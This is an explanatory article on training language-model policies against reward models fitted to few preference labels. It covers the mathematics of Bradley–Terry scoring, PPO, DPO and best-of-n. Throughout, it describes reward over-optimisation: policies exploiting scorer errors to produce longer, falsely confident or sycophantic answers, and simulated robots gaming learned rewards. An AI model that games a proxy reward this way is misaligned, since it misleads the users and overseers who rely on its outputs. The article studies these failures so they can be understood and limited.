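# Training a policy against a scorer learned from few preference labels: how scorer errors spread and what limits them

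## How a learned scorer stands in for missing preference labels

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then usually train it further so that people find its answers more useful. Much of this later training relies on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A *preference label* is the record of one comparison. Where labels are scarce, developers often fit a second model to them. This *scorer*, which most papers call a reward model, takes a prompt and an output and returns a number meant to predict human preference. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives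 a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward.

The reward has to come from data because language tasks rarely supply one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement-learning problem with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's effect is known exactly because it only appends that token. Unlike a board game, which ends with a winner, a summary or a piece of advice ends with no such signal, so people's judgments have to supply the reward.

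### Why labels run short

Estimates of what a preference label costs vary widely. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a study of how to simulate human feedback, paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour and spent $3,000 on comparisons for 10,000 instructions, or about 30 cents each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the price at $2 to $5 per comparison, with three annotators per pair. Neither figure covers the specialists needed to compare two proofs or two diagnoses, whose time is scarcer and more expensive. Public preference data on specialist questions are also scarce. According to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), only about 5.5% of the preference data from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, falls in its "expert" class of sophisticated, domain-specific prompts.

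A large language model can compare responses for much less money than people can. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* reports 68% agreement between machine and human labels. (The 85–90% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives seems high compared with these measurements.) But a policy trained on GPT-4's labels did somewhat worse than one trained on human labels, winning 50% of comparisons against a fixed older model in human evaluation, compared with 55%.

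Labels also go out of date, because people compare outputs from the initial policy and training then changes the outputs. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, picking the highest-scoring of 16 outputs raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. Comparisons between short answers are weak evidence about which of two long ones is better. Because of this movement away from the labelled outputs, called *distribution shift*, a number of labels that looked sufficient at the start of training may not be by the end.

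### From language model to scorer

To build a scorer, developers usually start from a copy of a language model. The model turns a prompt x and an output y into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y), which normally feeds a final layer that predicts the next token. The developers attach a new layer with a single output:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here u is a list of weights, and training adjusts both u and the underlying model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built scorers this way for summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 human comparisons. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) calls the design standard for models that take images as well as text.

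*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of scorer. A *discriminative* scorer outputs a number or a class directly. A *generative* scorer, or judge model, can write out its verdict as text. Developers compute an *implicit* scorer from the policy's own probabilities.

Fitting the scorer requires a rule that connects two scores to one label. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance of a preference depend on the difference in scores:

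P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If y⁺ is the output that the person chose and y⁻ the one rejected, training minimises the average over all labelled pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

Suppose the scorer gives one answer 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. If the first answer is labelled as preferred, the loss is 0.31. If the second is, the loss is 1.31 and its gradient with respect to the score difference is 2.7 times as large in magnitude, whether or not the label is correct.

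Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have given the same 73%. The labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of a prompt's scores leaves those differences unchanged, so no label could reveal the shift. A score of 3 on one question and 2 on another therefore can't be used to tell which was answered better. Researchers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

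Since the raw scores have no fixed meaning, the usual check is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of held-out labelled pairs that the scorer ranks in the same order as the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes 68–75% as good, which is close to the rate at which people agree. Stiennon and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the pooled votes of many raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

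### Three routes from the scorer to the policy

The scorer's number is called the *proxy reward* because it substitutes for the quality the developers want. It can influence the policy as a training reward, a filter on finished outputs, or a source of new labels.

The training reward is the oldest route for language models, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes an output, the scorer rates it as a whole, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights in small steps so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

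R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the current policy, π₀(y|x) its probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has doubled an output's probability, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the output loses 0.07 points. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the *KL divergence* from the starting policy:

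KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they part; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training thus maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the scorer was trained on. The second purpose matters more when labels are few, because people have checked the scores on only a small range of outputs. Some developers also train several scorers, called an *ensemble*, and lower the reward where they disagree, an approach known as *pessimism*.

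*Best-of-n* draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. This still shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Each answer delivered requires generating n outputs. With human labels, Dubois and colleagues measured a win rate of 51% for best-of-n, compared with 44% for the starting policy and 55% for PPO.

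Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) began as a way to do without a scorer. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

Subtracting two scores for the same prompt cancels the last term, so a developer can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss and train directly on the labelled pairs. A separate scorer can still be used to label new pairs. The current policy writes several outputs, the scorer ranks them, and DPO trains on the result as if a person had made the choice. The scorer's labels are called *pseudo-labels*, and labels from the trusted source are called *gold labels*. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used between 2,600 and 5,600 gold labels, depending on the task, to produce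 64,000 pseudo-labelled pairs.

No method is best in every comparison. Singhal and colleagues tested four artificial tasks with 50,000 gold labels, and DPO on scorer-labelled pairs did best on all four. On the task that rewarded unique nouns in a short text, it scored 33.2, against 24.9 for PPO and 12 for plain DPO, which trains on the original pairs. PPO did worse than plain DPO on two of the other tasks, but the two methods tied at 46.8% in Dubois and colleagues' simulated evaluation on general instructions.

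### The case for training a scorer at all

One objection to using a learned scorer is that it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it was fitted to, and new outputs that only the scorer has rated add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) formalises this objection by proving that if the scorer and policy can represent the same reward functions, and optimisation is perfect, then training through the scorer produces the same policy as training directly on the labels.

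In their experiments, however, training on pairs that the scorer picked from the policy's own fresh outputs gave better summaries of Reddit posts than training on the original labelled pairs. Both methods used the same labels, starting model and optimiser (DPO), so only the training pairs differed. The advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate as the researchers reduced the number of labels.

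Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a good scorer takes fewer labels than learning a good policy. Singhal and colleagues started from a similar hypothesis. If Swamy and colleagues are right, the advantage of using a scorer should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the gain shrank to about one point at most. There was no gain when the reward counted word overlap with a particular reference text, which a scorer could predict only by memorizing that text. These tests used small models on one kind of task, but I know of few explanations in this area that have been tested in ways that could so clearly have proved them wrong.

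A scorer can also rate as many new outputs as the policy can write. But when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set with extra prompts and scorer-made labels, the win rate barely moved.

Theory offers some support for the idea that learning to judge takes less data than learning to act. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, restates a result that, with n examples, a learned judge's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the shortfall of a policy that imitates varied experts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Four times the data would cut the judge's error to a quarter and the policy's shortfall to a half. However, the result concerns expert demonstrations with known rewards, and the judge's error grows with the length of the task.

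Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of the explanation. Separate scorers often rank outputs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does, and the researchers trace this to the implicit reward's heavier reliance on the exact words of an output. To test whether an implicit scorer must also learn to produce good outputs, they used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check and hard to find. The implicit scorer ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the separate scorer, even though the implicit scorer's model could not generate a single correct route. Both groups still find reasons to keep a separate scorer for ordinary text.

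### A large model in place of the human

Finding out when a scorer stops helping requires measuring true quality repeatedly during training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a model, and most later work on the question follows their design. They treated the output of a scorer with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, which they called the *gold reward*. This gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy scorers, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured both rewards as optimisation proceeded.

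This design lets researchers vary the number of labels or the size of the scorer while everything else stays fixed. They can plot exact curves because they can measure the gold reward at any point just by running a model. The curves show *over-optimisation* in detail, in which further training past some point raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues say that their design, which leaves out people, misses any gap between what labellers mark and what they want, as when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. They also warn that scorers may resemble one another more than they resemble humans. If the gold model and the proxy share a *scorer bias*, a systematic error such as higher scores for longer answers regardless of quality, the experiment counts that error as success.

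Disagreement among labellers also affects whether over-optimisation shows up in an experiment. Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods with human labels and with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell with further optimisation. With GPT-4's labels they did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. GPT-4 was too consistent to stand in for people. Its labels differed from their own majority vote 10% of the time, compared with 35% for human labels. When the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the fall returned. Noise cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with noise-free labels. But a synthetic experiment with a consistent labeller can make a scorer look safe to optimise for longer than it would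 be with human labels.

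## How the scorer's errors become the policy's errors

One of the prompts in Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A policy wrote many answers and a small scorer picked the best. Out of 10 answers it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 it picked a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The longer search raised the proxy score and lost the right answer. (Out of 30,000 it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too.)

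The scorer would always have overrated the tornado answer, but the error did no harm until the search ran long enough to find that answer. Errors that training can exploit this way have four sources: random error in the scores, kinds of output that appear in too few comparisons, rules that fit the labels for the wrong reason, and outputs unlike any that people compared. A shortage of labels makes all four worse.

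### Selection on random error

Suppose an output's gold reward is X and the scorer gives it X + Z, where Z is an error that has nothing to do with quality. An output with a very high score is probably good, and its error is probably positive as well. Gao and colleagues prove how the score divides between the two. Let X and Z be independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages. The best estimate of X from the score is then a straight line through zero, with slope

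Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z) = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

since independence makes the covariance of X and Z zero. For an output whose score is s above average,

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The rest of s is noise. Gao and colleagues call this effect *regressional Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of any gain in the proxy is real. Such a scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, which is a respectable figure for preference data. Now let it pick the best of 16 outputs. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the proxy's standard deviation is √2 times that of the gold reward. The proxy therefore rises by 2.5 gold standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.25. Other noise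 levels give the following, with gains in gold standard deviations:

| Noise variance relative to gold variance | Pairwise accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real | Proxy gain, best-of-16 | True gain, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 83% | 75% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 67% | 25% | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The worst scorer shows the largest rise in reward during optimisation, so a developer who used that rise to choose between these scorers would pick the worst one. Shrinking the scores to allow for the noise would correct the forecast, but it would not recover the lost quality, because the ranking and the selected output would stay the same.

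Scarce labels increase Var(Z). In a simple scorer with a fixed number of weights, the part of the variance that comes from fitting a random sample of n labels is roughly proportional to 1/n, so a quarter of the labels gives about four times as much of it. Gao and colleagues found that neural scorers of every size they tested did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same labels again barely helped. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over them to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655. The threshold may differ for current scorers, which start from much stronger language models.

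Labellers' mistakes add to the noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for suspicious labels, on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in the cleanest set, PKU-SafeRLHF, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The high figures are hard to take literally, since labels that were wrong 48% of the time would be nearly random. Cleanlab compares each label with a model's prediction, so it can also flag a defensible choice between two close answers. Pan and colleagues' algebra still holds at any noise rate. If a label is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on the wrong one, so the scorer partly learns the mistakes. The mistakes tend to cancel when there are many comparisons of similar outputs,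 but a large model can memorise them when there are few.

The slope Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) is always above zero, so a higher proxy reward should always mean a higher expected gold reward, though the gain is smaller than the proxy suggests. Yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, and they conclude that either the noise did not meet the conditions of their proof or something other than noise caused the fall. Their proof requires errors that are normally distributed or confined to a narrow range. If errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a long enough search selects outputs with enormous errors, whose true quality is no better than average, and the earlier gain disappears.

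### A lucky win for a rarely compared output

Large errors are most likely where there are the fewest labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that a single label can spoil training. Their example has three possible outputs with true rewards between 0 and 1. The best output, A, appears in a large share of the comparisons, while a bad output, C, may appear in only one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing A and C will still pick C 27% of the time when its reward is a full point lower. If that happens, the only label on C is in its favour. DPO then raises the probability of C relative to A, and no other comparison corrects this.

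The proposition holds for two or more comparisons and any strength of DPO's KL penalty. With a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%, the trained policy falls short of the best available one by more than 0.15 on the reward scale. The bound equals 37% times 27%, which is consistent with a 37% chance that C appears exactly once and a 27% chance that it then wins. The same result holds for the DPO variants IPO and SimPO, and for a third variant, χPO, when its penalty is weak.

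The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures distance from the starting policy, while the risk comes from moving away from the data. The starting policy in the example produces C as often as A, so producing C somewhat more often adds little to the penalty. Rashidinejad and Tian note that their result depends on where the labels come from. An earlier guarantee for χPO still holds if people compare the starting policy's own outputs, because an output it produces often will then usually appear in many comparisons. The guarantee doesn't protect developers who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers.

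The proof applies only to methods that train directly on the labels, without a separate scorer, but the weakness comes from the Bradley–Terry loss, which both approaches use. The loss on a comparison that C won keeps falling as C's score rises. If a scorer learned an independent score for each output, one win would push C's score up until something outside the data stopped it, such as ending training early. Real scorers compute scores from features that many outputs share, so other comparisons can correct the error, but the error can also spread to every output that resembles C.

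In a larger example, suppose 100 bad types of output are each compared once with a good one, and a bad output wins by chance 12% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model gives for a gap of two points. Although 88% of the labels are correct, about 12 bad types win their only comparison, and a scorer that follows the labels closely will rate them above the good output. Suppose also that the policy writes a good output half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the 100 bad types, so that the 12 false winners make up 6% of what it writes. Half its outputs are bad without selection, and 26% are bad with best-of-4. Best-of-16 has a 63% chance of including at least one false winner, and best-of-50 has a 95% chance. Whenever a false winner is included, the scorer picks it. With the same scorer, a little selection therefore helps but more leaves the policy worse off than none at all, a pattern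 that independent normal noise can't produce.

More labels per pair would reduce these errors. If three people judged each of the 100 pairs and the majority decided, about 4 false winners would remain, and with five judgments per pair, one or two would. But that takes 300 to 500 labels for only 100 types of output, and a language model can be wrong in far more than 100 ways. With a few hundred comparisons, most kinds of bad output will appear once or never.

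Training on sparse data can also worsen a policy that was already the best available. Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a case in which the data rarely include the policy's best output and that output loses a comparison by chance. Training then lowers the output's probability and reduces the policy's reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

### Rules that fit the labels for the wrong reason

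More judgments of the same pair average out random labelling errors, but they do less to correct a scorer that has learned the wrong rule. Suppose people prefer accurate answers, and the accurate answer is also the longer one in 99% of the labelled pairs. With 500 labels, only about five pairs can distinguish "accurate is better" from "longer is better". If each label is right 75% of the time, there is about a 10% chance that most of those five favour the longer answer. That is the risk from just one rival rule, and a neural network can represent a great many. When two rules agree on every labelled pair, the labels don't distinguish them, and the scorer tends to learn whichever is easier.

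Length is the best-studied case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained scorers on three preference datasets, then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies against them. The datasets were WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from users' votes) and RLCD (dialogue, with synthetic labels). PPO lengthened the average output on all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length alone, they sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the policy before and after training within each band. The gain within bands made up 53% of the total on Stack, 27% on RLCD and 2% on WebGPT, where almost all of the gain therefore came from moving to longer answers.

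Next they discarded the scorer and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. The length-trained policy beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. The language model that judged these comparisons may be biased towards long answers. But such a bias can't fully explain the results, because taking the longest of eight outputs from the starting policy gave longer answers than length training did on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48%. Training for length while staying close to the starting policy seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer. Without the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting one, the win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

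The scorers favoured longer answers much more strongly than the labels did. On WebGPT people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, yet among eight answers to the same question the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the scorers learned. For most training pairs, the difference in scores stayed close to zero throughout training. The pairs with large differences were mainly those where the longer answer had won, and when a scorer was confidently wrong, it had usually favoured the longer answer. The scorer therefore learned a simple rule from a small group of easy examples and little from the rest. When they balanced the RLCD data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. These datasets held between about 20,000 and 100,000 pairs, and a scorer fitted to a few hundred would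 have even less evidence against that rule.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*, which is causal confusion (learning a correlate in place of a cause) that happens while fitting a reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in simulated robots, using a known true reward to label every comparison. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Almost every movement in the data approached from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth (positive in front of the face, negative behind it) predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The scorer learned the signed gap. It ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but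 a robot trained on it moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. Its policy averaged 277 on the scorer, compared with 124 for a policy trained on the true reward, but it fed the person successfully only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for the other policy.

Current scorers still have such biases, although some now run in the opposite direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five scorers, including the one ranked first on the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. A scorer from 2023 could hardly tell right from wrong at equal length but rated the long correct answers highly. Several newer scorers sometimes rated a short wrong answer above a long correct one, because their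 developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

Hedging had a larger effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the scorers' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged. A policy trained against these scorers would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

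Other 2026 studies find similar biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average scores of 64 answers that agreed with a user's slanted prompt and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on some prompts across several benchmarks and with public scorers of various designs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases, including ones involving redundant whitespace and made-up supporting details. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Bradley–Terry scorers and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs set a plainly presented correct answer against a wrong one in a more elaborate style. A scorer with 4 billion parameters ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly and 41.3% of the hard ones, while one with 8 billion ranked 90.3% and 49.8% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so on the hard pairs the smaller scorer favoured the elaborate wrong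 answer more often than the plain correct one. Some remedies work, but *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one bias can shift the optimisation onto another, so a penalty on length may encourage flattery or false confidence.

### Outputs unlike any that people compared

A wrong rule can be harmless while outputs stay in the range where it agrees with the right one, but training moves them out of that range. If a scorer misjudges how much quality changes with length by 0.2 points per 100 words, its error is 0.2 points for an answer 100 words longer than the average labelled one, and 2 points for an answer 1,000 words longer. An error of 2 points could outweigh everything else about the answer. The uncertainty in a fitted slope is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. With a quarter of the labels, the typical slope error doubles, so the error reaches 2 points when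 an answer is only 500 words longer than average.

That calculation assumes that the straight line continues. Often it bends, and then even a perfectly estimated slope is misleading. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better within the training data, but extra length stops helping at some point outside it. They call this kind of failure *extremal Goodhart* and expect it to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it separately, but it fits the observation that simple random error could not have caused the fall.

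Training moves the policy toward the outputs the scorer rates highest, and among unfamiliar outputs these tend to be the ones it overrates most. Tien and colleagues' Reacher task, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, is an example. Their scorer ranked 96.6% of held-out pairs correctly, and it correctly rated trajectories in which the arm folded up below those in which it reached the target. But the data also contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward. Training exploited this correlation, and the resulting policy folded the arm and spun it at speeds absent from the labelled data. The scorer gave this policy 45 points, against 3 for a policy that mostly reached the target. Their true rewards were −43 and −6, respectively.

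A scorer that fits the labelled data better may not fit better elsewhere. Tien and colleagues measured how far two scorers of different sizes were from the true reward, using a distance that depends on which situations are considered. The larger scorer was slightly closer on the situations in the labelled data (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on those the policy visited during training (0.707 against 0.598), so a developer who compared them only on the labelled data would have picked the wrong one.

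For language models, preference labels can also cover less variety than their number suggests. Tien and colleagues' smallest dataset had 780 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairings of 40 trajectories. Similarly, a thousand comparisons among a few answers to each of a few dozen prompts may teach the scorer to rank those answers well but barely constrain its scores for anything else.

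### What more labels of the same kind would cure

If a developer buys more comparisons from the same people, on outputs drawn in the same way, random error is the part most likely to shrink, because independent mistakes cancel. Even that is not certain when a policy is trained against a flexible scorer. When Tien and colleagues' simulated labellers misjudged just under 3% of pairs, a larger dataset appeared to give worse policies than a smaller one with the same error rate. They did not establish why, and this is one result from simulated control, but it is a reason to check the policy rather than assume that adding noisy labels will help.

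Errors from thin coverage also shrink with more labels, but more slowly for rarer outputs. A kind of answer that makes up one in 10,000 outputs has a 67% chance of being absent from 2,000 comparisons. In 20,000 comparisons, it will appear about four times. The policy may produce hundreds of thousands of outputs during training, and if the scorer overrates this kind of answer, training will make it more common.

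Whether more labels correct a biased scorer depends on where its wrong rule came from. More labels help if they include pairs on which the right and wrong rules disagree, and people judge those pairs by the right rule. If people choose the longer answer partly because it is longer, more of their labels only reinforce the scorer's mistake. A similar problem arises when the scorer lacks information the labellers had. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues gave the scorer information about the spoon but not the food. The robot trained on that scorer brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the scorer had full information.

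Distribution shift is the clearest case where more labels of the same kind do not help. Further comparisons of the starting policy's outputs fall in the region that people have already labelled. Comparisons of the current policy's outputs would be informative, but people can collect them only after training has changed the policy.

Tien and colleagues repeated their experiments with three amounts of data, which gives a rough test of these distinctions. The success rates below are for policies trained on the scorer, except in the last column, which is for policies trained on the true reward.

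| Task | Measure | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | Held-out accuracy | 89.1% | 96.0% | 97.6% | |
| | Success | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Reacher | Held-out accuracy | 93.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% | |
| | Success | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Itch scratching | Held-out accuracy | 86.9% | 91.8% | 92.8% | |
| | Success | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

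Sixty-seven times as many labels turned near-total failure into moderate success at feeding and made almost no difference to scratching an itch. Scratching depends on a combination of contact, movement and force that the scorer never managed to assemble from its inputs. When the researchers gave it one extra input, a flag for whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply. In a fourth task, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, more labels did correct the scorer: with 780 comparisons it rated its own policy above the expert, and with 52,326 it rated the expert higher. (The policy trained on the larger set still ran poorly, which Tien and colleagues put down to the reinforcement learning.)

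A developer could not have predicted from held-out accuracy which task the robot would do better on. With 7,140 comparisons, the feeding and Reacher scorers both ranked about 96% of pairs correctly, but the robot trained against one succeeded eight times as often as the robot trained against the other.

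## How much optimisation a small label set can support

A developer with M comparisons has to decide how far to let the policy move and how much improvement to expect. Stiennon and colleagues collected the most direct human evidence on how optimisation affects quality. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter scorer on about 47,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, then used PPO to train policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the scorer predicted, and under the strongest optimisation the scorer's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

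Policies trained with penalty strengths of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the starting policy, so halving the penalty moved the policy five times as far. The series extended to about 250 nats. The final policies, trained against scorers fitted to about 65,000 comparisons, ended at 18 nats with the smaller model and 14 with the larger. People preferred both policies' summaries to the reference summaries. These figures are a useful reference point, but they apply to PPO on texts of fewer than 48 tokens, with many more labels than most small projects have.

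Stiennon and colleagues also trained scorers of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised pairwise accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the scorer's size raised it by about 1.8. If the same trend held below 8,000 labels, cutting them to 1,000 would lower accuracy by only about 3.3 points. They did not test that range, and scorers with similar accuracy on held-out pairs can produce very different policies, as the robot experiments showed.

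The scorer's accuracy also changes as the policy changes. The larger scorer agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs written by the starting model and 62.3% of pairs written by the trained policy. Most of that drop may come from harder comparisons, because agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%.

### What best-of-n costs in nats

With best-of-n, a researcher can set the amount of optimisation by choosing n. The KL formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives 0.19 nats for best-of-2 and 8.0 for best-of-8,192. Once n is large, drawing ten times as many outputs adds about 2.3 nats.

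*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Always selecting the better answer would give a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The divergence can't exceed this however many answers the developer draws, but the formula's value keeps growing with n.

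The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same output twice. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same upper bound by another route, along with bounds for other measures of divergence. The formula is safe to use for long free text, but it can greatly overstate how far the outputs have moved in classification or one-word answers.

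### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used their synthetic gold scorer to trace how the gold reward changes with KL. They wrote the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and measured the gold reward R relative to that policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning, which they ran without a KL penalty,

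R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each set of experiments, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The initial gain is faster when α is larger and runs out sooner when β is larger. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then predicted the result at n = 60,000, or 10 nats, well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold for very small values of d.

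Setting the slope of the best-of-n formula to zero gives the point at which a developer should stop:

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β)

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or about best-of-1,400, with a gain of 1.25. If β is 0.3 instead, it peaks at 2.8 nats, or about best-of-43, with a gain of 0.83. Raising β by half cuts the best n by a factor of more than 30 but the gain by only a third.

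Based on the same numbers, stopping too early is probably safer than stopping too late. A developer who stops at best-of-43 when best-of-1,400 was right gets a gold reward of 1.11 out of a possible 1.25, or 89%. One who goes to best-of-1,400 when best-of-43 was right gets 0.63 out of 0.83, or 75%. At four times the KL of the true peak, the gold reward is back at its starting level.

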